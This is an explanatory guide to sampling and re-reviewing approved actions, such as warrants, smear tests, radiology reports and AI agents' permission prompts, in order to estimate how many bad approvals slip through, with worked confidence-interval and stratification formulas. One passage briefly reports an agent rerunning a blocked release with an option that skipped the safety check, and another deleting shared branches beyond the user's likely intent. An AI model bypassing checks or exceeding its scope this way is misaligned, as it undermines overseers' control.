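# Re-reviewing a sample of approved actions to estimate how many bad ones slip through

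## What re-reviewing approved decisions can measure

Re-review sampling estimates how many mistakes get past a person whose job is to approve things. An organisation draws a random sample of past approvals and has someone with more time or expertise judge each one again. Banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms all have checkpoints where someone decides whether to let through a payment, scan, warrant application or post. Many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, now also need a person's permission before some of their actions. A busy checkpoint can produce thousands of approvals, including some that are wrong, and hardly any are otherwise checked again.

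An approved action is anything the checkpoint let through, whether a command, a payment, a report or a post. The first reviewer is the person who approved it, and the second reviewer is the person or model that judges it again. A bad approval is an approved action that the first reviewer should have rejected under a stated standard.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Most organisations already know what share of requests their reviewers approve, but even a very high share isn't evidence about how carefully the reviewers looked unless something is known about the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate is right if 97% of the requests are harmless and the users stop the other 3%, but it is far too high if a fifth of the requests are dangerous.

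Search warrants show that this problem persists even with excellent data. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), an empirical study in the *Harvard Law Review*, covers 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between 2017 and 2020. Judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and 98.14% in the end, excluding applications that officers withdrew. The median review took about three minutes. Officers may almost never submit an application that falls short of the legal standard, or judges working at that speed may miss some that do. *Unwarranted Warrants?* accepts that the first explanation may account for much of the result but argues that the second also plays a part. The study had no measure of the applications' true quality, so it could not determine from the approval rate alone whether 98% was too high.

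Comparing reviewers with one another helps a little. Some Utah judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If they all saw similar applications, they cannot all have applied the standard correctly, but the gap does not show which judges were wrong. Officers also told the researchers that they sometimes held a request until a more favourable judge came on shift, so the applications may not have been similar.

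The rate also depends on what goes into the count. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013), which rules on government requests for surveillance, told the Senate that its approval rate of over 99% covered only final applications. The rate left out requests that government lawyers had changed or dropped beforehand, often after hearing that a judge would refuse them. Texas Public Radio (2013) reported that the court demanded changes to 24.4% of applications over one three-month period. Changes that frequent suggest that someone was reading the applications, but the approval rate did not reflect them.

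Reading the approved requests again would settle the matter. The Utah researchers did this for a small random subsample of affidavits, the sworn statements on which officers base their requests. They found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague, others that rested on uncorroborated evidence, and errors that the judge had not caught. The work was too slow to extend to the whole dataset, so it produced troubling examples but no error rate. Proposals for overseeing AI agents now include the same idea. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists "sampled review quality", along with rejection rate and approval latency, as evidence that human approval is more than a formality.

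### Two rates from the same mistakes

In its simplest form, the method starts with a list of every approval from the period in question, called the sampling frame. Someone picks entries from the list at random, and the second reviewer judges each one against the standard. Someone then divides the number of bad approvals by the number judged.

Suppose an agent proposes 50,000 actions and 500 of them are bad. The first reviewer rejects 1,500 (100 bad and 1,400 harmless) and approves the remaining 48,500.

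| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Approved | 400 | 48,100 | 48,500 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Medical statisticians use the same two-by-two layout for diagnostic tests, with "positive" in place of "rejected". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) plainly explains the measures calculated from it, five of which matter here.

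| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | bad actions as a share of all proposed actions | 500 / 50,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | share of bad items that the reviewer flags | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| Specificity | share of harmless items that the reviewer leaves unflagged | 48,100 / 49,500 = 97.2% |
| Bad-approval rate | bad approvals as a share of all approvals | 400 / 48,500 = 0.82% |
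| Miss rate | bad approvals as a share of all bad actions | 400 / 500 = 80% |

The last two rows describe the same 400 actions and differ only in the denominator, yet one figure makes the checkpoint look well run and the other makes it look broken. The bad-approval rate is also called the false omission rate or elusion rate. The miss rate is also called the false negative rate, and it equals 100% minus the sensitivity. People who have to deal with the consequences of approved actions need the bad-approval rate to know what share of those actions are bad, while people deciding whether the checkpoint is worth having need the miss rate.

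The example also shows that reviewers with the same approval rate can miss very different numbers of bad actions. This reviewer approves 97% of actions when 99% are harmless, and so rejects three times as many actions as there are bad ones, but still approves four-fifths of the bad ones. A second reviewer with the same approval rate might include all 500 bad actions among the 1,500 rejected. That reviewer's miss rate would be zero, as would the share of approved actions that are bad. A third might reject 1,500 actions at random without reading any. About 15 bad actions would be rejected and about 485 approved, for a miss rate of 97%.

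The reviewer in the table catches a fifth of the bad actions and has a bad-approval rate of 0.82%. A reviewer who reads nothing has a rate of 1.00%, which is only slightly higher. When bad actions are rare, nearly all approved actions are harmless whatever the reviewer does, so a bad-approval rate below 1% doesn't prove that the reviewer is vigilant.

The bad-approval rate can also be higher than the miss rate. Monaghan and colleagues describe a screening measure for prostate cancer that cleared only 273 of 2,162 men and sent the rest for a biopsy. It cleared 10 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer. The bad-approval rate was therefore 3.7% (10 of 273), and the miss rate was 2.0% (10 of 499). A checkpoint that stops almost everything can miss only a small share of bad items, yet those can still make up a noticeable share of the few items it approves.

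How the base rate enters becomes clear from a formula, which is the one that Monaghan and colleagues give for negative predictive value, turned round to count the errors:

bad-approval rate = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all actions that are both bad and approved, which is 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. The part in square brackets is the share of all actions that the reviewer approves, which is 97%. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.82% again. If the reviewer stays just as vigilant, with the same 80% miss rate, but 10% of proposed actions are bad, the bad-approval rate rises to about 8.4%. If only 0.1% are bad, it falls to about 0.08%.

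If an organisation's bad-approval rate has halved since last quarter, its reviewers may have improved, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays constant when the base rate changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat that assumption as safe for most purposes with a diagnostic test, but note that study design and the population can affect sensitivity. The assumption is less safe for a person clicking through prompts.

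### An old confusion

Re-reviewing approvals yields the bad-approval rate but not the miss rate, because the second reviewer sees only the approved row of the table. A random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain about eight bad ones on average, which suggests a bad-approval rate of roughly 0.8%, or roughly 400 bad approvals among all 48,500. Calculating the miss rate also requires the number of bad actions the first reviewer caught. Those 100 actions are in the rejected row, which the second reviewer doesn't check.

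People have confused the two rates for decades. In cervical screening, laboratory staff examine smears of cells under a microscope and report most of them as negative. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines a laboratory's false negative rate as missed cases divided by missed cases plus cases found, which is the miss rate. In the report's example, a laboratory finds 20 positives among 1,000 slides, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more. The false negative rate is 5 / 25, or 20%, while the same five cases are about 0.5% of the negative slides.

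An appendix to the report, *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, reviews published false negative rates, which range from under 1% to 93%. Some of the low figures were actually bad-approval rates, meaning the share of negative smears that were wrong. The two rates differ widely wherever the appendix gives both for one study. When Yobs and colleagues rescreened 19,474 smears, 2.0% of the negatives turned out to be wrong, and the false negative rate was 30%. Some of the very high figures came from rescreening only the earlier smears of women who later received a serious diagnosis. This kind of rescreening is useful for finding where a laboratory goes wrong, but, as the CDC insists, only a random selection of negatives gives a rate for the laboratory as a whole.

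The CDC's formula can also mislead if someone carelessly applies it to reviews of actions, because it counts every case found at the first screening as a true positive. In the running example, counting all 1,500 rejections as correct would give a miss rate of 400 / (400 + 1,500), or 21%. The true rate is 80%, because 1,400 of those rejections were harmless actions. A correct estimate requires judging a sample of the rejections as well, as is commonly done in document searches for lawsuits.

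The terminology is still inconsistent. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) propose that social media platforms meet a reporting duty under EU law by sampling what the moderation system left up, having people label it, and counting the violations. They call the share of violations in that visible content the "false negative rate", although by the older definition that term means the share of all violations that the system missed. Their calculations do keep the two quantities separate, and show how much they can differ. When a simple keyword filter was run on 1.7 million comments, 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic, but it had caught only 33% of all toxic comments, for a miss rate of 67%. Its overall accuracy, the share of all comments it handled correctly, was still nearly 95%. Accuracy is even more misleading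 in the running example, where the reviewer is right 96.4% of the time and someone who approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "false-negative rate" for the miss rate, the fraction of dangerous actions that a checker lets through. Readers have to check the denominator to know what such a rate measures, including in experiments. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%. All 238 actions were bad, so this is a miss rate and can't be compared with a bad-approval rate from ordinary use.

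### What counts as bad

All of these figures depend on someone's decision about which actions are bad, and "bad" can mean at least three things. An action can cause harm. It can break a policy, whether or not it causes harm. Or it can be something the user did not want, even if no rule forbids it and another user would have wanted it.

Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes cases where these differ. When a safety check blocked a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, which breaks a sensible policy even if the release goes perfectly. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of development in a code project, and the agent started deleting the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user may also explicitly ask for something destructive,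 so when Anthropic graded past sessions, it scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. EU law similarly distinguishes online content that is illegal from content that violates a platform's own terms.

Some of these meanings are easier to judge afterwards than others. A second reviewer can usually check an action against a written policy from the record alone. To judge what the user wanted, they need the user's instructions, which may be ambiguous. To judge harm, they may need to know what happened next, which the first reviewer could not have known. For example, a judge who approved a search warrant did not make a bad decision just because the search found nothing, if the affidavit met the legal standard when the judge read it. The policy standard is therefore the most practical of the three for routine re-review, but a checkpoint can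 score well on it while approving harmful actions that the policy did not anticipate.

What the second reviewer sees also limits which errors re-review can find. The CDC distinguishes smear tests that miss disease because the laboratory overlooked abnormal cells on the slide from those that miss it because the clinician's sample never picked up the cells. Rescreening can reveal only the first kind of error. Similarly, if a permission prompt hid the detail that made a command dangerous, a second reviewer who sees only the prompt will approve the command too.

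The measured error rate also depends on how serious a mistake must be to count. In cervical screening, rescreeners may count a negative report as wrong only if the slide shows a definite precancerous lesion or worse, or they may also count slides with atypical cells of uncertain significance. In a study by Slagel and colleagues, which the CDC tabulates, switching from the stricter definition to the looser one on the same 435 slides raised the share of negative reports counted as wrong from 0.7% to 3.4%, and the false negative rate from 9.4% to 25.0%. The CDC allows the looser definition for a laboratory's internal checks, where a false alarm does little harm, and requires the stricter one when an outside agency is evaluating the laboratory.

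A fivefold difference is large enough to turn a reassuring result into an alarming one, or the reverse, so the standard has to be written down before anyone opens the sample. An organisation that settles the definition afterwards can choose one that gives the result it wants, perhaps without noticing. Wei and colleagues raise the same worry about the EU's reporting rules, which leave "accuracy" undefined and so let each platform pick the definition that suits it.

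A usable standard is specific. For a coding agent, it might require reviewers to reject any command that deletes data outside the project folder, unless the user named that data in the request. It should also specify what the second reviewer sees and how hard they should look, though practice differs on the latter. The CDC wants rescreeners to work at the pace and depth of routine screening, because an exhaustive search does not reproduce normal practice. A slower and more expert second reviewer will find more errors, including some that no first reviewer could have caught in the time available. Those are still bad approvals, and the people they affect will want them counted, but it would be unfair to blame the first reviewer for all of them.

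## Drawing the sample and setting its size

Once the standard is written, someone has to decide which approvals the second reviewer will see, and how many. A badly chosen sample gives a wrong estimate, and making it bigger doesn't help. If the sample is too small, the estimate will be too imprecise to tell a careful first reviewer from a careless one.

### From a complete list to a random draw

Gaps in the sampling frame are easy to overlook because the result doesn't show that rows are missing. RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), is the most common scheme for checking radiologists' reports in the US, and it has such a gap. Under its rules, a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores the report on the patient's earlier scan of the same area. The scheme therefore misses patients who never come back for another scan, and it can't show whether their reports were better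 or worse than the rest. A log of agent actions would have a similar gap if it lost entries whenever a session crashed. Comparing the number of rows with a separate count of the approved actions that agents carried out would reveal the gap.

Each row also needs a definite unit. Levine (2014), in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search large document collections, points out that an email with attachments can count as one document or several, and that the error rate changes with the choice. If every agent session contains 40 approved actions and one of them is bad, then 2.5% of approved actions are bad, but 100% of sessions contain a bad one. The single action is the natural unit when the first reviewer decides on each action separately. The session is better when the harm comes from several steps that look innocent individually. An approver-day,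 meaning everything one person approved on one day, suits questions about fatigue. Merging duplicates also changes the rate. If thousands of repeats of one harmless command are merged into a single row, bad approvals become a larger share of the remaining rows.

To draw the sample, someone freezes the list, numbers the rows and has software pick row numbers so that every row has the same chance. Taking the first 300 approvals of the month, or the ones with the shortest logs, would not give every row the same chance. Software only imitates randomness, but Levine considers the imitation good enough. Someone who keeps the starting number can also repeat the draw later and show that nobody tampered with it.

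The sample has to be drawn after the first reviewers have made their decisions. A reviewer who knows that a particular request will be re-reviewed may take more care over it, and the sample then measures how reviewers behave when they know they are being checked. The starting number should stay unknown to first reviewers until the period has closed. They can know that sampling takes place, as long as they can't tell which approvals will be sampled.

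Levine also advises that the second reviewer should not know the earlier decision. If the sample contains only approved actions, the reviewer can infer that decision, so it helps to mix in some rejected ones.

The second reviewer then has to judge every item in the sample, and good plans often fail at this step. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, describe a Canadian practice whose software picked 2,241 reports at random. The ten reviewing radiologists checked 1,705 of them. One reviewer skipped none and another skipped 74%. The reviewers disagreed with 12 of the reports they checked, or 0.7%. If one in twenty of the roughly 535 skipped reports had also contained an error, the rate for the whole sample would have been 1.7%.

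Skipped cases may be worse than average. In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), a radiologist named Broder describes colleagues who pass over cases with significant errors because they don't want to give anyone a poor score. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that in RADPEER the most complex cases go unreviewed when time is short. An honest report therefore includes the number of sampled approvals that nobody judged, and the second reviewer should never swap an awkward case for an easier one.

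### What happens when people volunteer cases

Many organisations skip the random draw and ask staff to report mistakes they come across. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas ran this method alongside a compulsory one from November 2010 to March 2013. *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review*, by McEnery, Riley and Steele, compares the results.

Under the voluntary system, radiologists could score any earlier report they came across while reading a new scan. Under the mandatory system, software chose an earlier report, prompted the radiologist to score it, and showed an alert if they tried to finish without scoring it. The chosen reports were already signed and up to 18 months old, so the radiologists who wrote them could not have known which ones a colleague would check.

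The table gives disagreements as a share of all reports scored, calculated from McEnery and colleagues' counts.

| Diagnosis that the first radiologist missed or got wrong | Voluntary (77,723 reports) | Mandatory (46,391 reports) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that radiologists would not usually make | 1.30% | 0.76% | 1.7 |
| One they should usually make | 0.90% | 0.33% | 2.8 |
| One they should almost always make | 0.17% | 0.03% | 6.1 |
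| All disagreements | 2.37% | 1.11% | 2.1 |

The voluntary rate is twice the mandatory rate overall and six times as high for the worst errors. McEnery and colleagues presume that radiologists will interrupt their work to record a colleague's mistake but seldom record that a report was fine. They are more inclined to record a mistake when it is glaring. More data would not have helped, since the voluntary sample was already the larger of the two.

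Pooling the two systems would be no better, because the combined rate of 1.90% depends on how many reports of each sort it includes. Voluntary submissions fell after the prompts began, so a pooled rate would have fallen even if the radiologists had made as many mistakes as before.

The mandatory figure of 1.11% is probably closer to the truth than 2.37%, but it may be too low. Reviewers could agree with one click but had to type a reason to disagree, so a hurried reviewer had some incentive to agree.

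Volunteered cases are still useful for finding mistakes to learn from. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a comparison by Jason Itri and colleagues in one abdominal imaging department. A year of random review covered nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 minor discrepancies and nothing worse. A year of volunteering produced 190 cases, all errors, of which 94 were significant and 36 major. Itri and colleagues suggest that departments move away from random review, which is reasonable if the aim is teaching. But the volunteered cases can't give an error rate, because nobody counted the reports that volunteers looked at and didn't submit.

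### Turning the count into a range

Suppose that the second reviewer judges 1,000 randomly drawn approvals and finds eight bad ones. Another draw of 1,000 might have contained five, or twelve. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the 0.8% in the sample. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is the most cautious of the common versions. For x bad approvals in a sample of n, its 95% limits are as follows:

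lower limit = the rate at which a sample of n would contain x or more bad approvals 2.5% of the time

upper limit = the rate at which a sample of n would contain x or fewer bad approvals 2.5% of the time

The spreadsheet formulas for the lower and upper 95% confidence limits are BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) and BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x). For 8 bad approvals in a sample of 1,000, the limits are 0.35% and 1.57%. Across the 48,500 approvals in the running example, that is about 170 to 760 bad approvals, a range that includes the true number, 400.

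If the second reviewer finds nothing bad, the lower limit is zero and only the upper one matters. When the true rate is p, each draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n draws are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

Dividing 3 by the sample size to get the bound is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a clean sample of 40, the exact bound is 7.2% and the rule gives 7.5%. For a clean sample of 300, both are 1.0%.

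A clean sample of 40 is therefore very weak evidence. The first reviewer who reads nothing has a bad-approval rate of 1.00% and would still produce a clean sample about two times in three. The rule also explains how Itri's department could find no major errors in nearly 1,700 random reviews when 36 were reported voluntarily. A clean sample of that size only puts an upper limit of about 0.18% on the rate, or 35 major errors per 20,000 reports.

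Some published bounds are a little higher than 3/n because they come from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. The two-sided limit is 8.8% for 0 in 40 and 1.2% for 0 in 300. The two kinds of limit are sometimes mislabeled, as in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint about AI code review. It gives a "rule-of-three" value of about 2.1% for no errors in 178 claims, but that is the two-sided exact limit. The rule of three gives 3/178, or 1.7%.

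All of these bounds assume that the second reviewer would recognise a bad approval. A careless reviewer can miss every bad approval in a sample, however large it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30, but tells readers of a "zero events" result to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked.

The formula in most introductory textbooks, the sample rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly here. If the sample has no bad approvals, it gives a range of zero width, as though the rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated AI evaluations and found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. Their simulations covered rates of every size, and the formula is less accurate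 when the rate is near zero. Levine's rule of thumb is to use it only when n exceeds 9(1 − p)/p, which at a rate of 0.82% means at least 1,083 approvals.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a different approximation that works even when the rate is near 0% or 100%, and they consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports them. In its tests on yes-or-no data with 15 to 100 items, Wilson's 95% intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time, against 83.7% for a textbook-type interval. For 8 in 1,000, Wilson gives 0.41% to 1.57%, so the choice between it and the exact method hardly matters. The exact interval always contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, which is useful when the result will reassure other people.

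### What precision costs

Before the draw, the textbook formula is still handy for a rough sample size. Turned round, it gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected rate and e is the acceptable error either way. Many sampling plans use n = 385, which comes from setting p at 50% and e at five percentage points. That is fine for an opinion poll but useless for bad approvals. Levine shows that applying the five-point margin to three hits in 385 gives a range from −4.2% to 5.8%.

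For a rate of 0.82%, a sensible margin of error might be a quarter of the rate either way, or about 0.2 percentage points. The formula then gives a sample of about 7,400 re-reviews, which would take a second reviewer 370 hours at three minutes each. Widening the margin to half the rate either way reduces the sample to about 1,850.

The precision of the estimate, relative to the rate itself, depends almost entirely on how many bad approvals the sample contains. A margin of a quarter of the rate either way requires about 61. If roughly one approval in 120 is bad, finding 61 takes about 7,400 reviews, and if the rate is a tenth of that, it takes about ten times as many. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* describes a large private practice whose radiologists completed 29,044 random reviews and disagreed with 0.69% of the reports,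 with an interval from 0.60% to 0.79%. The roughly 200 disagreements gave a margin of about a seventh of the rate.

In the running example, even 7,400 re-reviews would give a range of about 0.62% to 1.03%, which still includes the 1.00% of a reviewer who approves and rejects at random. Sampling risky approvals more heavily can reduce the number of re-reviews needed, provided that someone weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

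Checking only whether the rate of bad approvals is below some limit takes less work than estimating the rate. If a sample of about 300 approvals contains no bad ones, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and auditors have tables of such sample sizes. But a good checkpoint will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 has no bad approvals only 22% of the time. Levine instead uses a larger sample and allows a few errors. His example sets a looser limit of 10%. If reviewers must have no errors in 29 documents to pass, one with an acceptable true error rate of 1% would fail a quarter of the time. With 61 documents and up to two errors allowed, that reviewer fails less than 5% of the time, and the test protects just as well against a 10% error rate.

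The team has to set the sample size before the results come in. Levine warns against looking at 400 results, disliking them, and adding another 600 before deciding. A team that stops sampling only when the result looks good will usually get a good result eventually.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

The number of approvals hardly affects how large the sample needs to be. The chance that a randomly drawn approval is bad equals the share of approvals that are bad, whether there are 2,000 approvals or 100,000. According to Levine's tables, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes an error-free sample of 277 documents from a population of 2,000 and 298 from a population of 100,000, a difference of only 21.

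The number of approvals in the frame noticeably affects the margin of error only when the sample includes a large share of them, because fewer are then left unreviewed. The margin is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of approvals in the frame and n is the number sampled. This correction reduces the margin by about 1% for a sample of 1,000 from 48,500 approvals, and by 29% for 1,000 from 2,000. In the running example, it reduces the number of re-reviews needed from 7,400 to about 6,400.

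Common rules such as "review 10% of cases" take none of this into account. US laboratories have long rescreened 10% of negative cervical smears, and MD Anderson set its prompts to produce reviews equal to 5% of each radiologist's caseload. Under a 10% rule, a team with 400 approvals a month would review 40. If it found no bad ones, the upper bound on its rate of bad approvals would still be about 7%, so the team would learn very little. A team with 48,500 approvals would review 4,850, and the same result would give an upper bound of about 0.06%, but that may be more work than the team needs to do.

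Sampling a fixed percentage keeps the number of bad approvals that could escape notice roughly constant. If a 10% sample contains no bad approvals, the full set probably contains no more than about 28, whether it has 400 rows or 48,500. That could be a reason to choose a percentage if every bad approval is a disaster, but then 28 is unlikely to be acceptable.

### When approvals come in clusters

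The formulas so far assume that sampled approvals are independent, but approvals from the same session often aren't. If an agent misunderstood its task, many of its actions may be bad in the same way, and a first reviewer who approved one of them probably approved the others. Reviewing whole sessions is convenient because the second reviewer reads the background only once, but ten approvals from one session provide less information than ten from different sessions.

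Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of sampled approvals per cluster, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike approvals in the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than approvals from different clusters and 1 if each cluster is either all bad or all harmless. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent approvals that would be equally informative. With ten sampled approvals per session and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 1,000 approvals give as much information as about 357 independent ones. If a sample of 300 contains no bad approvals, it is equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of bad approvals rises from 1% to 2.8%.

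In Kwon's preprint, a difference between two AI review pipelines lost statistical significance for this reason. One pipeline found a planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and the other in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). But the 24 runs were three repeats on each of eight pieces of code, and across all the pipelines tested, the three repeats either all succeeded or all failed in 21 of 32 cases. When Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the units, p rose to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. More repeats would not have fixed this, and Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 different pieces of code would be needed.

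Drawing single actions at random from the whole frame mostly avoids clustering by session, since 1,000 draws from 48,500 seldom land in the same session. The actions can still cluster by first reviewer, though. If five first reviewers made all the approvals, the sample may describe those five well but be poor evidence about a sixth. Software can adjust the margin of error for clusters afterward, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data.

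### Comparing two months or two reviewers

Managers usually want to know whether things are getting better, and that takes far more re-reviews than a single estimate because the uncertainty in both months' figures contributes to the uncertainty in the change. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains eight bad approvals in March and another of the same size contains four in April. The estimated rate has halved, but the margin of error on the drop of 0.4 percentage points is about 0.7 points either way, so the true rate may have risen a little.

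A standard formula gives the sample needed in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 0.82% to 0.41% takes about 5,700 re-reviews in each month, and detecting a smaller fall, to 0.62%, takes over 26,000.

Comparing individual first reviewers is harder still, because each one's approvals make up only part of the sample. If 100 approvals per reviewer are re-reviewed, a reviewer with the average rate of 0.82% has a 44% chance of having no bad approvals in the sample, and one with twice that rate has a 19% chance. Rankings based on samples this small would mostly reflect luck.

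## Weighting the sample towards risky approvals

With a simple random sample, the second reviewer spends most of their time on approvals that were never likely to be bad. If an agent's log holds thousands of commands that list files and a few hundred that delete them, it makes sense to re-review a larger share of the deletions. Deletions will then be overrepresented in the sample, so the raw share of bad approvals in it will be too high. Weighting can correct this if someone recorded each approval's chance of selection and every chance was above zero.

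### Counting each approval by the inverse of its chance

Suppose the team splits the 48,500 approvals in the running example into two strata, or groups that it samples at different rates. The high-risk stratum holds 4,850 commands that delete data, change access rights or send something outside the company, and 6% of them (291) are bad. Of the other 43,650 approvals, 0.25% (109) are bad. The second reviewer judges 346 high-risk approvals and finds 21 bad ones, then judges 654 of the others and finds two.

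The raw count is 23 in 1,000, or 2.3%, almost three times the true rate of 0.82%. The stratified estimator instead takes the rate in each stratum and averages the rates according to how many approvals each stratum holds:

estimated rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

Here N_h is the number of approvals in stratum h, N is the number in the whole frame, n_h is the number re-reviewed in that stratum, and x_h is the number of those that were bad. The example gives 10% × 21/346 + 90% × 2/654, or 0.88%.

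The inverse-probability estimator reaches the same figure by another route. A high-risk approval had a 346 in 4,850 chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for about 14 approvals. Each of the others stands for about 67. The 23 bad approvals therefore represent about 428 in the log, which is again 0.88%. In general:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (y_i / π_i)

where the sum runs over the sample, y_i is 1 for a bad approval and 0 for a harmless one, and π_i is the approval's chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased because an approval with a 1 in 50 chance turns up in one sample out of 50 and counts as 50 when it does, so on average it counts once. This version also works without strata, when every approval has a different chance.

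Each sampled action has to keep the weight it had when the sample was drawn, even if the second reviewer discovers that a command from the low-risk stratum was dangerous. Moving that command to the high-risk stratum would cut its weight from 67 to 14 and make the estimate too low.

Without weights, targeted re-review measures only how often errors turn up in the items it checks. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that rescreened every negative smear from clinics where over 20% of smears were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from its other clinics. This targeted rescreening found errors in 5.9% of smears, compared with 3% for a random tenth of all negatives. The 5.9% is the error rate for the rescreened smears only. If the laboratory drew the 5% at random, it could use the same results to estimate the error rate for all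 its negatives, by giving each rescreened smear a weight of 1 if it came from the high-abnormality clinics and 20 if it came from the others.

### How to divide the re-reviews

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large. For the stratified estimator it is

standard error = √( Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

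where p_h is the true rate in stratum h. The standard error is smallest when each stratum's share of the re-reviews is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), its size times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, derives a rule of the same form for models that forecast rare events. In the running example the products are about 1,152 for the high-risk stratum and 2,180 for the rest, so about 35% of the re-reviews should go to high-risk approvals.

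| Split of 1,000 re-reviews (high-risk / other) | Standard error, in percentage points | Bad approvals expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.29 | 8 |
| 100 / 900 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 346 / 654 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.23 | 31 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.46 | 54 |

With the best split, 1,000 re-reviews are as informative as about 1,730 chosen by simple random sampling. Getting the margin of error down to a quarter of the rate either way would take about 4,300 re-reviews instead of 7,400, which is still a lot of work.

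The last row shows why a sample shouldn't be judged by how many bad approvals it contains. With 900 re-reviews in the high-risk stratum, the second reviewer finds more than twice as many bad approvals as under the best split, but the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample. Each of the 100 re-reviewed approvals outside that stratum represents about 437 approvals, so one bad approval among them raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points.

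Nobody knows the two rates beforehand, so the team has to guess them from a pilot or from last month's results. The guess can be rough, because an even split is nearly as precise as the best one here, and a poor guess widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate. Software can also adjust the split as results come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) presents one such method and recommends combining it with a minimum quota for each stratum, since a small pilot can lead the team to spend early re-reviews on the wrong stratum.

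A quota matters most where bad approvals are rarest. Even with 654 re-reviews, the low-risk sample will contain no bad approvals about 19% of the time. The formula would then estimate zero bad approvals in that stratum, with no uncertainty. But by the rule of three, up to 0.46% of the stratum's approvals, or about 200, could be bad.

### What happens if the low-risk stratum is skipped

A team short of time may re-review only the high-risk approvals. In the running example, it would find that 6% of them are bad but miss the 109 bad approvals elsewhere, which are 27% of all bad approvals. If the team reported 6% as the overall rate, its estimate would be about seven times the true rate of 0.82%. If it assumed that all the other approvals were fine, it would report 0.60%.

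An error of that size might be tolerable if it stayed constant, but the team can't tell whether it does. Suppose first reviewers start wrongly approving a new kind of command that nobody has classed as risky, and the rate of bad approvals in the low-risk stratum rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. The true overall rate is now about 2.9%, but the team still reports 0.60%. Reviewing more high-risk approvals wouldn't reveal the increase. Re-grading only the agent sessions that an automatic monitor flagged would likewise miss an increase among the unflagged sessions.

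### Pinterest's daily measurement

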